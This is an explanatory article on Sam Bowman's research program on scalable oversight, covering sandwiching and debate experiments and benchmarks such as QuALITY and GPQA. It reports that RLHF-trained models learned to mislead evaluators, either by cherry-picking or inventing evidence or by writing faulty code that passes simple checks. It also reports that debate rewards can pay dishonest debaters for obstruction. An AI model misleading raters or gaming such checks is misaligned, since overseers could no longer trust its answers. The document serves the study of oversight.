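# Sam Bowman's research program on scalable oversight of AI systems

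## The problem of supervising a system that knows more than you do

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising an AI system that outperforms its supervisors at the task. It is clearest with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions on subjects their users know little about. Sam Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, took up the problem around 2022, when he went on leave to the AI company Anthropic. Others had already proposed solutions, but hardly anyone had tested them, and much of Bowman's work went into designing the tests.

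Suppose a group of people with no medical training wants sound health advice from a language model, and they aren't allowed to consult a doctor or the medical literature. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy raised this case in 2021 with OpenAI's GPT-3 in mind, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses it as an illustration. The model's training text contained far more medical research than any clinician could read, but it also contained outdated and debunked research and many uninformed social media posts about illness. An answer may draw on any of it. The group could ask the same question in many ways and accept only the answers that stay the same. This would probably help, but the model could also repeat a popular myth consistently.

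Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran something close to this as a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. Given the full text of a scenario, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same chatbots to work out what was wrong named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group relying mostly on internet search or their own knowledge. Much of the gap came from poor communication. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out information the model needed. But some of the gap looks like a failure of judgment. Of the conditions the chatbots suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in people's final answers, so choosing among the suggestions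 hardly improved accuracy. A newer model than those tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) might ask better questions, but that alone wouldn't make the patient a better judge of its reply.

### Why human ratings stop working

The usual method for making a language model helpful, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), depends on people's ability to judge its outputs. People rate the outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. This trains the model to be correct only when the raters can tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. If they can't, both answers earn the same reward, and training also rewards anything that makes a wrong answer harder to catch.

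Wen, Zhong and colleagues, including Bowman, measured the gap between human approval and correctness in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One small model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice; another wrote short programs. Human evaluators had three minutes for each question or ten for each program, and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. RLHF raised their approval rate by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for answers, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points for programs, but correctness barely changed. With a reward model built from ratings of the same kind of task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The question-answering model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model had learned to write faulty code that passed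 the simple checks evaluators tend to run.

The programming result partly reflects the setup, which rewarded models for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward was a fairly good stand-in for human raters, correlating with their verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one human and another. The time limits also matter, because an evaluator with an hour would have caught more. The study therefore shows what happens when raters are rushed, which resembles a lack of expertise but is not the same. Still, ordinary RLHF was enough to produce the result, even though nobody had trained these models to deceive.

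### What counts as scalable oversight

Bowman and colleagues define scalable oversight as the ability to give models reliable supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that stays effective once models reach broadly human-level performance. Their definition of the failure it should prevent is more unusual. A system is *capable* of a task if some small-to-moderate intervention gets it to perform well, for example further training on a modest amount of good data, or a few worked examples in the prompt. It is *misaligned* on that task if it is capable in this sense and yet performs poorly when someone simply asks. A model with no medical text in its training would be incapable of giving medical advice, and better supervision of its answers would not supply the missing knowledge. A model that can give good advice but by default repeats what people post on forums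 is misaligned, with no hostile intent required. (The paper does have worse cases in view, including future models that mislead people on purpose.)

In a 2023 podcast, Bowman told the Stanford linguist Chris Potts that building an AI system involves both teaching it how language and the world work and communicating what its builders want from it. Potts objected that this described the everyday practice of improving any AI system. Bowman replied that the term "alignment" is most useful for thinking about future systems, where one can imagine a model that already knows how to do everything you want and still doesn't do it. Potts also asked whose wishes the model should follow. Bowman said that technical researchers tend to leave that question to people working on governance, but he was not sure the two kinds of work could be separated completely.

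The 2022 definition is hard to apply to questions that nobody can answer. To show that a model is capable, someone has to supply good examples of the task and recognize good performance, and nobody can do either for such questions. Evaluators may therefore be unable to tell from a model's behavior whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

By December 2023, Bowman's goal was narrower than supervision in general. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk to alignment researchers, Bowman (2023) described it as a method for using language models to "reliably, correctly answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer". Bowman put reliability ahead of coverage, and was content for many questions to stay unresolved as long as the resolved ones were right. If a new disease appears and a model proposes molecules to try as drugs, for example, a tentative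 answer given for unknown reasons is of little use. Bowman also wanted a person to understand why each accepted answer is correct, and not defer to the model. Limiting the goal to factual questions leaves out much of what people want from AI systems. Which illness fits a set of symptoms is a factual question, but whether a risky operation is worth having depends partly on what the patient cares about.

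He gave two reasons why this would help with safety. First, many of the worst scenarios involving deceptive AI depend on a system convincing people of false things, and a reliable way of getting true answers would make that harder. Second, models trained on human approval tend towards sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, and a rater who can first find out how the model understands a situation can give more useful feedback. The raters in the RLHF study had to decide whether an argument was honest without that help.

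### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed *sandwiching* as a way to test methods for getting answers that no human can check. Researchers try the methods on questions that some humans can check, choosing a task on which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The non-experts want the task done well but lack some knowledge or skill it requires. The model has most of that knowledge but does not apply it reliably. The experts can do the task but take no part until the final evaluation. In the medical case, the non-clinicians would work with the model by any means except consulting a clinician or anything a clinician had written, and doctors would then grade the result.

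Bowman and colleagues describe the research program as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep trying to align the model until they are convinced they have succeeded. Experts then compare its behavior with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and rerun the inner loop until they can say whether any method of that type works on the task, how often it fails and how much harm its failures would do. They eventually want the inner loop to succeed on the first attempt, across many tasks, without expert feedback, because everyone will be in that position once models surpass the experts.

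The experts resolve the catch in the definition because they can establish what the model is capable of and distinguish justified confidence from unjustified confidence. Extending the results to models that outperform every expert is still an extrapolation. It is reasonable if the difficulty comes mainly from the gap between supervisor and model, but weaker if very capable models fail in ways that present models can't. The design also needs experts who agree. Doctors mostly share a standard for good medical advice, but it is unclear who would count as an expert on a contested moral question. Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, using multiple-choice questions and an answer key in place of the experts.

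### Debate

Sandwiching is a way to test oversight methods, and the method Bowman put the most work into was *debate*. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, each agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent would expose a lie.

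"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents debating where someone should go on vacation. One agent suggests Alaska, and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the debate had stopped earlier, the judge might have chosen wrongly. But the judge never needs a list of every consideration about every destination, because two strong opponents will steer towards the one line of argument that decides the matter.

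The mathematical case borrows from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge H who can carry out only quick checks can settle a question q alone by computing H(q), which covers the class of problems called P. If an agent may offer evidence x for the judge to check, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), "there is an x that passes the check", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may then raise any objection y, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), "there is an x that survives every objection". Each further turn adds another quantifier (∃ or ∀). When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE if both agents play perfectly. These are the problems solvable with a modest amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time.

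Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question too large to check directly. Alice states how many primes there are below a billion, and how many of them lie in the lower and upper halves of that range. If her total is false, at least one of the counts for the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and Bob again picks a false part. After about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since real judges are people and real agents don't play perfectly. In their one experiment, agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, whose accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels. This is weak evidence about arguments in words, because words can be used to lie and the revealed pixels could not.

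The main doubts about debate concern the judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists among its open questions whether telling the truth remains an advantage outside easily checked facts, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. A listener at the 2023 talk worried that training might converge on a dishonest debater that hides its errors exactly where human judges can't detect them. Bowman replied that he had in mind a small group of heavily trained judges, and that a careful judge would probably learn to avoid any fallacy after being fooled by it enough times. He conceded that if some flaws in human reasoning can't be trained out, "then none of this works".

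Bowman's version of debate is also less ambitious than the original. His judge should accept an answer only after seeing a fully satisfactory case for it, even if one debater has clearly argued better. This gives some protection when both debaters miss the same point. But it rules out questions for which even the simplest correct argument is too complicated for a person to follow, which are the questions the complexity results were meant to cover.

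### How the program took shape

Before Bowman worked on oversight, he worked on measuring how well models understand language. He completed a doctorate at Stanford in 2016, with Potts and Chris Manning as advisers, and went straight to the NYU faculty. He helped build several of the standard tests of language understanding, including SNLI, which has about 500,000 pairs of sentences, and the GLUE and SuperGLUE collections. Models mastered these tests much faster than he had planned for. The first papers to use GLUE left out one of its nine tasks as impossible, but better-trained models soon began to solve it.

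The people writing the test material changed over the same years. Bowman told Potts that the early data came from online crowdworkers with little vetting, later data from freelancers the team knew individually, and one recent set almost entirely from advanced doctoral students. He attributed this to newer tests needing far fewer examples, so researchers can spend more on each. The change may also be an early sign of the oversight problem, with fewer and fewer people able to write a question that was hard for a model and vouch for the answer.

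Bowman turned publicly towards long-term risk with a 2021 position paper, *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, in which he argued that researchers who played down the successes of language systems were making it harder to prepare for much more powerful ones. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, he described the paper as an attempt to introduce the field to concerns about AI risk. By his own account, his research leave from NYU began in summer 2022. He led a new Alignment Research Group there from 2022 to 2024 while working at Anthropic.

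Most of the experiments came out of collaborations between NYU and Anthropic. At NYU, Alicia Parrish worked with Richard Pang and Nitish Joshi on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that became the main testing ground. Julian Michael and David Rein ran debates between people with Salsabila Mahdi, and Rein led the work on a harder set of questions, on graduate-level science. At Anthropic, Ethan Perez, who had also come from NYU, advised on the 2022 sandwiching experiment. Tamera Lanham helped turn the ideas about debate into a coherent agenda, and Ansh Radhakrishnan led the company's first trials with language models as the debaters. Bowman has stayed at Anthropic. MATS's *Sam Bowman*, a profile from a training program for AI safety researchers, lists him as leading a group that works on AI alignment and welfare, with a focus on evaluation, and as still on leave from NYU.

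## Testing oversight with questions that non-experts cannot answer

Hiring doctors as the experts in a sandwiching experiment is slow and expensive. QuALITY, the question set from Bowman's group at NYU, offered a cheaper alternative in which the experts are people who have read a story and the non-experts are people who haven't.

### Questions about long stories

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) created *QuALITY* to test whether language models could understand long documents, not yet to study oversight. They collected 381 texts of about 1,500 to 6,000 words, most of them science fiction stories. Freelance writers, many with a background in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote questions with four answer choices. One question asks how someone called Sara feels about a Chevrolet ad. A keyword search would find the ad but probably not the answer, which is that she regrets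 reacting before she had watched all of it.

Two groups of people then checked the questions. In the speed test, five people per question read the question and the choices, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. Another three to five people read the whole text with no time limit. A question stayed in the set if a majority of the untimed readers and the writer agreed on one choice, and most of the untimed readers found it clear and answerable. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 passed. The speed test only identified the harder half of the set (49.9%), the questions that most skimmers got wrong. On a sample of the questions, new readers voting in groups of three got 93.5% right overall and 89.1% right on the hard ones. The best model of the time scored 55.4% on the full set.

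This gap suits oversight research because experimenters can control who counts as an expert. Anyone fluent in English can become one by reading the story, which takes about half an hour. The answer key is fairly trustworthy, and quotations can support claims about the story. The drawback, as with the rushed raters in the RLHF study, is that someone who hasn't read the story will usually understand the decisive passage once a model points to it, which isn't true of a patient looking at a medical paper.

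### Ten people and an unreliable assistant

For the 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues used QuALITY and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests for high-school, university and professional exams. People were non-experts on QuALITY because they had only five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. On MMLU, they lacked the subject knowledge the questions required, such as law or chemistry.

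The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Anthropic had trained it with RLHF to be helpful. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, recruited five participants for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and then a different 100 without it. On MMLU, the assistant did not automatically see the question, so participants had to decide what to tell it. On QuALITY, the story was already in the chat. Participants chose an answer and one of five confidence levels, from 25% (a pure guess) to certainty.

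| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, combined vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, simply asked | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Best model result | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, combined vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

For the best model result, the assistant wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a second model trained on human preferences picked the version to use. The combined vote weights each person's answer by their confidence. The expert figure for QuALITY comes from people who read the stories without a time limit, while the one for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do.

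People working with the assistant scored about ten points higher on both tasks than the best result from the assistant alone. They beat unaided people by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. The participants had not been trained in a method and worked one out as they went. Their notes are probably the most useful part of the experiment for anyone designing a better one.

On MMLU, participants came to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Several asked for definitions and background facts before showing it the question, so that a confident wrong answer would not influence them early on. They also turned each answer choice into a separate true-or-false question and reset the chat in between, which cleared the assistant's memory of the conversation. If the assistant called two incompatible choices true, participants could tell that at least one of its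 answers was wrong. Resets also helped because the assistant readily accepted corrections and would go along with a participant's misunderstanding. The average MMLU conversation had 10.9 turns and two resets.

With only five minutes for a QuALITY question, participants hardly ever reset the chat. They asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the story for it. Even when the assistant paraphrased, it often mentioned something searchable, such as a radium gun. This worked for questions about events. On questions about the story's message, the assistant was more likely to invent details or rely on very weak hints in the text.

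### How much the result supports

The evidence for a gain on MMLU is weaker than it appears from the individual averages. Four people voting together scored 66.0% without the assistant, which matched the best model result, and 78.0% with it. With 100 questions in each condition, sampling error alone could shift either figure by eight or nine points. On QuALITY, the vote's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 86.0%, a gain far too large for sampling error to explain.

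These figures also exclude two of the ten participants. In each group, one person did far better unaided than the other four, scoring 84% against their 57% on MMLU and 89% against their 49% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues suspected that one was good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, though they couldn't fully rule out cheating. Excluding them is defensible because both outperformed the model, so they weren't non-experts in the sense that sandwiching requires. But the averages therefore describe people with plenty of room to improve. Someone who scores 89% alone might gain nothing from an unreliable assistant, or might do worse.

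Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which is a more serious departure from sandwiching. Seeing the answers doesn't seem to have taught them much about the subject, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first half of the questions and the second. But it let them find out which tactics worked. Without that feedback, they would have had to decide for themselves when a method was reliable enough to use.

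The clearest failure was overconfidence. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. On QuALITY it did so for 89 questions, with 88% correct. The groups were therefore practically certain of roughly 16 wrong answers on MMLU and 11 on QuALITY. The voting rule may be partly responsible, because it multiplies the participants' probabilities together as if their errors were independent. If four people each choose the same answer with only 60% confidence, the rule gives it more than 99%. But the participants had all been talking to the same assistant, so its mistakes could easily have led them all to the same wrong answer.

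On MMLU, the assistant raised individual participants' average confidence from 54% to 80% and their accuracy from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. On QuALITY, confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to the actual accuracy of 77%. Confidence probably matched accuracy better on QuALITY because participants could check what the assistant said against the story, while MMLU participants had little to check it against except their own limited knowledge.

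It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from knowledge the model had but failed to use. Bowman and colleagues treat the gap between the model alone and the model with a person as preliminary evidence of misalignment as they define it, but some of the gap must reflect what the people knew and worked out. The experiment shows that ordinary question sets can provide the conditions for sandwiching, and that a model which is often wrong can still make people more accurate. Bowman and colleagues did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use.

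### A weaker model in place of the person

Experiments with people take weeks to set up, and every change to the method means running them again. In 2022 Bowman proposed a faster version for pilot work, in which a deliberately limited language model replaces the human non-expert. This would let researchers try out an idea in a few hours. For example, a small model could judge a debate between two larger ones on exam questions, or a model that can only take in short texts could question another that has read a long story.

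Two models from the same family may differ only in ability. If the stronger one always gives its best answer, the weaker one should just copy that answer, which leaves nothing to oversee. Experimenters therefore have to add the misalignment themselves. Debate does this automatically, because one side has to defend a wrong answer, but it limits the experiment to adversarial methods. Telling the weaker model that its assistant can't be trusted doesn't make the assistant any less trustworthy. Adding random errors would also imitate misalignment poorly, since asking the same question twice exposes many random errors but not a myth that the model repeats consistently. Using a weaker model in place of a human also gives researchers no practice with people and their blind spots. Bowman kept human experiments as the priority and saw model-only experiments as a way to decide which ideas deserved a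 human experiment.

### GPQA and the search for harder questions

QuALITY's stories proved too short for testing long debates. Debaters support their claims by quoting the story. Bowman explained in the 2023 talk that a long enough debate therefore shows the judge the entire story, and the judge can then read it and ignore the debaters. The stories are also freely available online, so judges have to work without internet access. Bowman wanted questions that a careful judge would still need the debaters' help to answer, even with hours to spare and every ordinary resource.

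GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), Rein's set of science questions, came out in November 2023 to meet that need. People with PhD-level training in biology, chemistry or physics wrote multiple-choice questions in their own subfields. Another specialist in the same subfield tried each question to check that an expert could find the answer. Question writers from other fields also tried it with web access, often for half an hour or more. The questions that best separated experts from non-experts tended to require practical laboratory knowledge as well as a grasp of difficult concepts. One involves a reaction that produces a bright yellow compound, and papers that discuss the compound may never mention its color.

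Experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and skilled non-experts 34%, according to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a leaderboard page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Guessing would give 25%. Bowman reported 39% for GPT-4 with a search tool, only slightly above the non-experts, so the model then knew too little to be much use as a debater. The expert score is also surprisingly low. If a second specialist disagrees with the answer key on about a third of the questions, either the specialist or the key is often wrong.

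Most researchers now use a subset called Diamond, which according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* consists of 198 questions that the expert checkers answered correctly but no more than one in three non-experts did. Models soon caught up: in Vals AI's tests, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50.3%, OpenAI's later o3 84.1%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, 91.7%. The highest score that Artificial Analysis lists is 96.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its main index in September because the scores had saturated. According to the trade publication R&D World, Anthropic also plans to stop reporting results on the test, on which Claude Mythos 5 scored 94.1%.

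Comparing these scores with the experts' 65% would be misleading, because the Diamond questions were chosen for the subset on the basis that experts got them right. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page uses an expert baseline of 69.7% for Diamond, and other estimates are nearer 80%. The leading models score well above both figures.

Top models may also have reached the limits of the answer key. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 20 specialists, 17 of them with doctorates in a relevant field, to recheck the Diamond questions. They marked seven of the 198 as unreliable because of disagreements with the original question writers. A model that scores 96.3% also misses about seven questions, though not necessarily the same ones, so a mismatch between a top model and the key is no longer good evidence that the model is wrong.

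### When no expert stands above the model

A non-expert using GPT-6 Astra to answer GPQA questions would do best to copy its answers. By the 2022 definition, the model isn't misaligned on this task, because it does well when simply asked. If copying the model gives the best score, an experiment can't distinguish good oversight from blind trust. GPQA answers can still be checked against a key, since the question writers started from things they already knew. New questions are harder to grade, because a specialist who disagrees with the model may well be the one who is mistaken.

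Researchers can still use the design if they move everything down a level, with a weak model or a non-expert as the judge, an older, mid-ability model under supervision, and an answer key at the top. They can also instruct a strong model to argue for wrong answers. Both approaches give an experiment that can fail, but using an older model tests a method only on models that are already out of date, and when a strong model is told to argue for wrong answers, the deception comes from an instruction. Recchia and colleagues recommend using weaker judges with older question sets, but note that methods that work on unsaturated sets are more likely to carry over to future models.

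Before the scores saturated, Bowman and Schiefer discussed in *Intelligence Testing*, a joint interview with *Asterisk* magazine, whether a method that passes a sandwiching test on one version of Claude might fail on a more capable one. Bowman called this "a real worry" and wanted three kinds of support before relying on such a method. More question sets can help with the first, successful experiments across many subjects and models, but not with the other two: a theoretical reason to expect the incentives to favor good oversight, and evidence from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

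FindTheFlaws is a collection of question sets for testing oversight. In most earlier oversight experiments, researchers recorded only whether the judge reached the right verdict, so a judge who rejected a wrong answer for a bad reason counted as a success. Recchia and colleagues provide correct and flawed worked solutions, with experts' notes on what is wrong with many of the flawed ones. The questions cover medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law, and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. For the GPQA questions, GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions, and specialists rewrote most of them so that the errors would fool a non-expert, even one with time to search the web.

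In the 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues tested models up to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both from spring 2025. On the GPQA material, the best model located the first error in 69.1% of the flawed solutions. This result is better than it looks, because o3 agreed with the specialists on the location only 78.5% of the time even when it was given the correct solution. GPT-4o was about as good as some stronger models at telling flawed solutions from correct ones but worse at saying what the flaw was, a difference that scoring only the verdicts would not have shown.

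The medical questions show how quickly experts can lose the advantage over models that sandwiching depends on. Recchia and colleagues picked these questions mainly because an earlier GPT-4 had got them wrong. Clinicians, who spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could look things up, agreed with the official answer only a little more than half the time. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. Some of this disagreement may reflect differences between British and American practice, and the main results exclude those 97 questions. In 80.4% of the remaining flawed answers, the best model identified the problem that an expert had described, while a single clinician did so in 34.4%. In the 2025 version, Lojban was the only subject in which a human expert still clearly beat every model. By the 2026 version, o3 had matched the expert in Lojban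 too.

The hardest task in the collection involves arguments that reach the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reason. The best model found the mistake in 40.1% of these arguments and human programmers found it in 26.4%, although the programmers often disagreed about what the mistake was. Both models and people do better when a bad argument ends in a wrong answer, because they can notice that the answer is wrong. Bowman's standard for oversight is that a person should understand why an accepted answer is correct, and meeting it also requires catching bad arguments for right answers.

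## Does debate help a judge find the truth?

Debate relies on opponents to catch each other's bad arguments, because each gains by finding them. Bowman's group at NYU tested this twice in 2022 with arguments written by people, and debate did not help the judges either time.

### Two failures in 2022

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran the first test, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 experienced writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, in at most 500 characters plus one to three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to choose between the two answers. The workers saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. They did best with the story and the quotations, without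 the arguments. A quarter of the workers in a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments. The researchers suspected that the format was too limited, because the writers had argued independently and had not rebutted each other.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added rebuttals. Ten writers attacked the existing arguments and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their side. The 16 judges, who were the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes and could abstain. With only the story and quotations, they got 74.8% of questions right and 17.5% wrong. With arguments and rebuttals, they got 72.2% right and 20.7% wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. When the payment scheme favored abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers was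 about the same with arguments (13.3%) as without (13.7%). Poor writing probably doesn't explain the lack of benefit, since the average argument scored above 7 out of 10 for quality. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate might not suit reading comprehension, though it could still help with highly technical questions.

### The protocol Bowman and Lanham wrote

Bowman and Tamera Lanham then set out a more demanding version of debate in a working draft quoted in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023). Two debaters, usually copies of one model, argue for the two possible answers to a question. They talk freely with each other and with the judge, but must back factual claims with evidence the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or runnable code. The judge practices extensively on questions with known answers and may leave a debate undecided if neither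 side makes a complete case.

In the original proposal, a debate narrows to a single point and the judge rules on that, whereas here the judge weighs the whole conversation. Bowman and Lanham expected this to be less brittle, but also to make some questions extremely laborious to settle and others impossible. They allowed debates to end undecided because a judge who had to pick a winner could easily pick the wrong one when faced with *obfuscated arguments*, long chains of reasoning containing an error that neither debater can locate.

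The debaters learn by reinforcement learning from the judge's confidence. In Radhakrishnan's experiments the judge was itself a model, which gives each answer a raw score called a logit. A debater's reward was the logit of its own answer minus that of its opponent's. This difference equals the log-odds, so if the judge gives answer A a probability p:

reward for A = ln(p / (1 − p))
reward for B = −ln(p / (1 − p))

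If the judge is 75% confident in A, the odds are 3 to 1, so A receives a reward of ln 3, about 1.10, and B receives −1.10. At 50%, both receive zero. At 95%, the odds are 19 to 1 and the rewards are about 2.94 and −2.94.

A debater assigned the wrong answer can therefore benefit without winning. If the judge is about to finish 95% confident in the other answer, and the debater can confuse the discussion enough to bring that down to 50%, its reward rises from −2.94 to zero. Allowing debates to end undecided protects the judge from accepting false answers, but it also rewards debaters for obstruction.

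### Debates between people

Models could barely handle QuALITY at the time, so Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used people as both debaters and judges. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of NYU's student debate team. The judges saw only short quotations from the story, which the debaters chose. Judges could question both sides for as long as they liked, but each extra round slightly lowered their score.

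The comparison condition was *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single adviser assigned to argue for one answer, which is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of RLHF, where a rater sees the output of one system that may have learned to sound right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly compares consultancy to an ordinary user deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer.

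Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single adviser argues without an opponent (p = 0.04). The debates were also 68% as long as the consultancies. The opponent helped mainly by bringing out evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key passage out of a dishonest adviser. Dishonest advisers won 40% of the time.

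This doesn't contradict the 2022 results, because the comparison had changed. In 2022 the baseline was a few minutes with the story, and adding arguments didn't improve on it. In 2023 judges didn't have the story, and they did better with two advocates than with one. The second comparison is closer to what scalable oversight is for, where the supervisor can't make use of the source. But Michael and colleagues also let debates run longer and let judges ask questions, and their data can't show which change mattered. They added consultancy only in June, four months into the study, so the mix of participants also differed between debate and consultancy.

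Some QuALITY answers are arguable, and the researchers put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%. The two best judges got all 36 of their debates right. But Bowman said in the 2023 talk that judges had confidently chosen the wrong answer on "6% or 7%" of the questions, after months of practice at several hours a week. These confident errors matter more than the 84% accuracy, because debate is supposed to make resolved answers trustworthy. Some of the errors look easy to fix. In a third of the mistaken debates, the judge had stopped after one round or right after changing sides, before anyone could respond. In 46%, the honest debater had left out important evidence. Better debaters would do this less often, but they would also defend wrong answers more effectively.

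When GPT-4 was the debater or adviser, debate gave no advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at lying, and judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

### Debates between models

At Anthropic, Radhakrishnan trained Claude 2 to debate by self-play, with one model arguing both sides. Earlier models had struggled to engage with an opponent, so each side wrote one long argument without seeing the other's. A second copy of Claude 2 acted as the judge and was trained alongside the debater, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge, trained on the same questions but shown no arguments, stayed at about 67%. The debater gained about 100 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough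 to win roughly 64% of debates against its earlier self.

Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy. The judge was also learning at the same time, which could explain the whole gain in accuracy.

Stronger evidence for such a link came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a paper Bowman helped advise. The researchers made debaters more persuasive without further training, for example by having one model write up to 16 versions of an argument and another pick the most convincing. The debaters became relatively better at arguing for the truth, and judges became more accurate. When the researchers optimized lone advisers the same way, accuracy fell, partly because the model judge sided with the strongest advisers over 90% of the time.

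In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael fixed this by training a judge on human verdicts. They then trained a small Llama 3 model to win debates, which raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training lone advisers made no clear difference. Debaters trained on the log-odds reward won only 42% of their debates against debaters rewarded with the judge's plain confidence.

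The table puts these hidden-story experiments together. Guessing would give 50%, and the rows aren't strictly comparable because the questions and judges differ.

| Accuracy (%) | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People debating, human judges | – | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 debating, human judges | – | 80 | 78 |
| Claude 2 debating, trained model judge | 67 | – | 78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo debating, model judge | 48 | 54 | 76 |
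| GPT-4 Turbo debating, human judges | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Llama 3 debating, trained model judge | – | 68 | 77 |

### Is it debate, or just a way of finding quotations?

In every row of the table, the debaters can read something the judge can't. A debater who only picks good quotations will help such a judge, so it remains unclear whether refutation, the mechanism Irving and colleagues had in mind, also helps.

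Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge two advisers' arguments side by side, each written without seeing the other. The judge's accuracy was 75%, close to the 77% it reached with debate. Accuracy was also as high after one-turn debates, which allow no rebuttal, as after two-turn debates. Most of the gain over a single adviser therefore seems to come from seeing evidence for both answers.

Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their experts differed from their judges only in access to information. They also relied on a tool that marked quotations as genuine, without which a debater could invent a different story. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that a DeepMind team found no benefit from debate on tasks with no hidden text, including GPQA and MMLU, with a weaker model as judge.

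Later results are more favorable, but only under some conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution and a critic said whether it agreed. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. The critic didn't help in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Adding rebuttals again made no difference.

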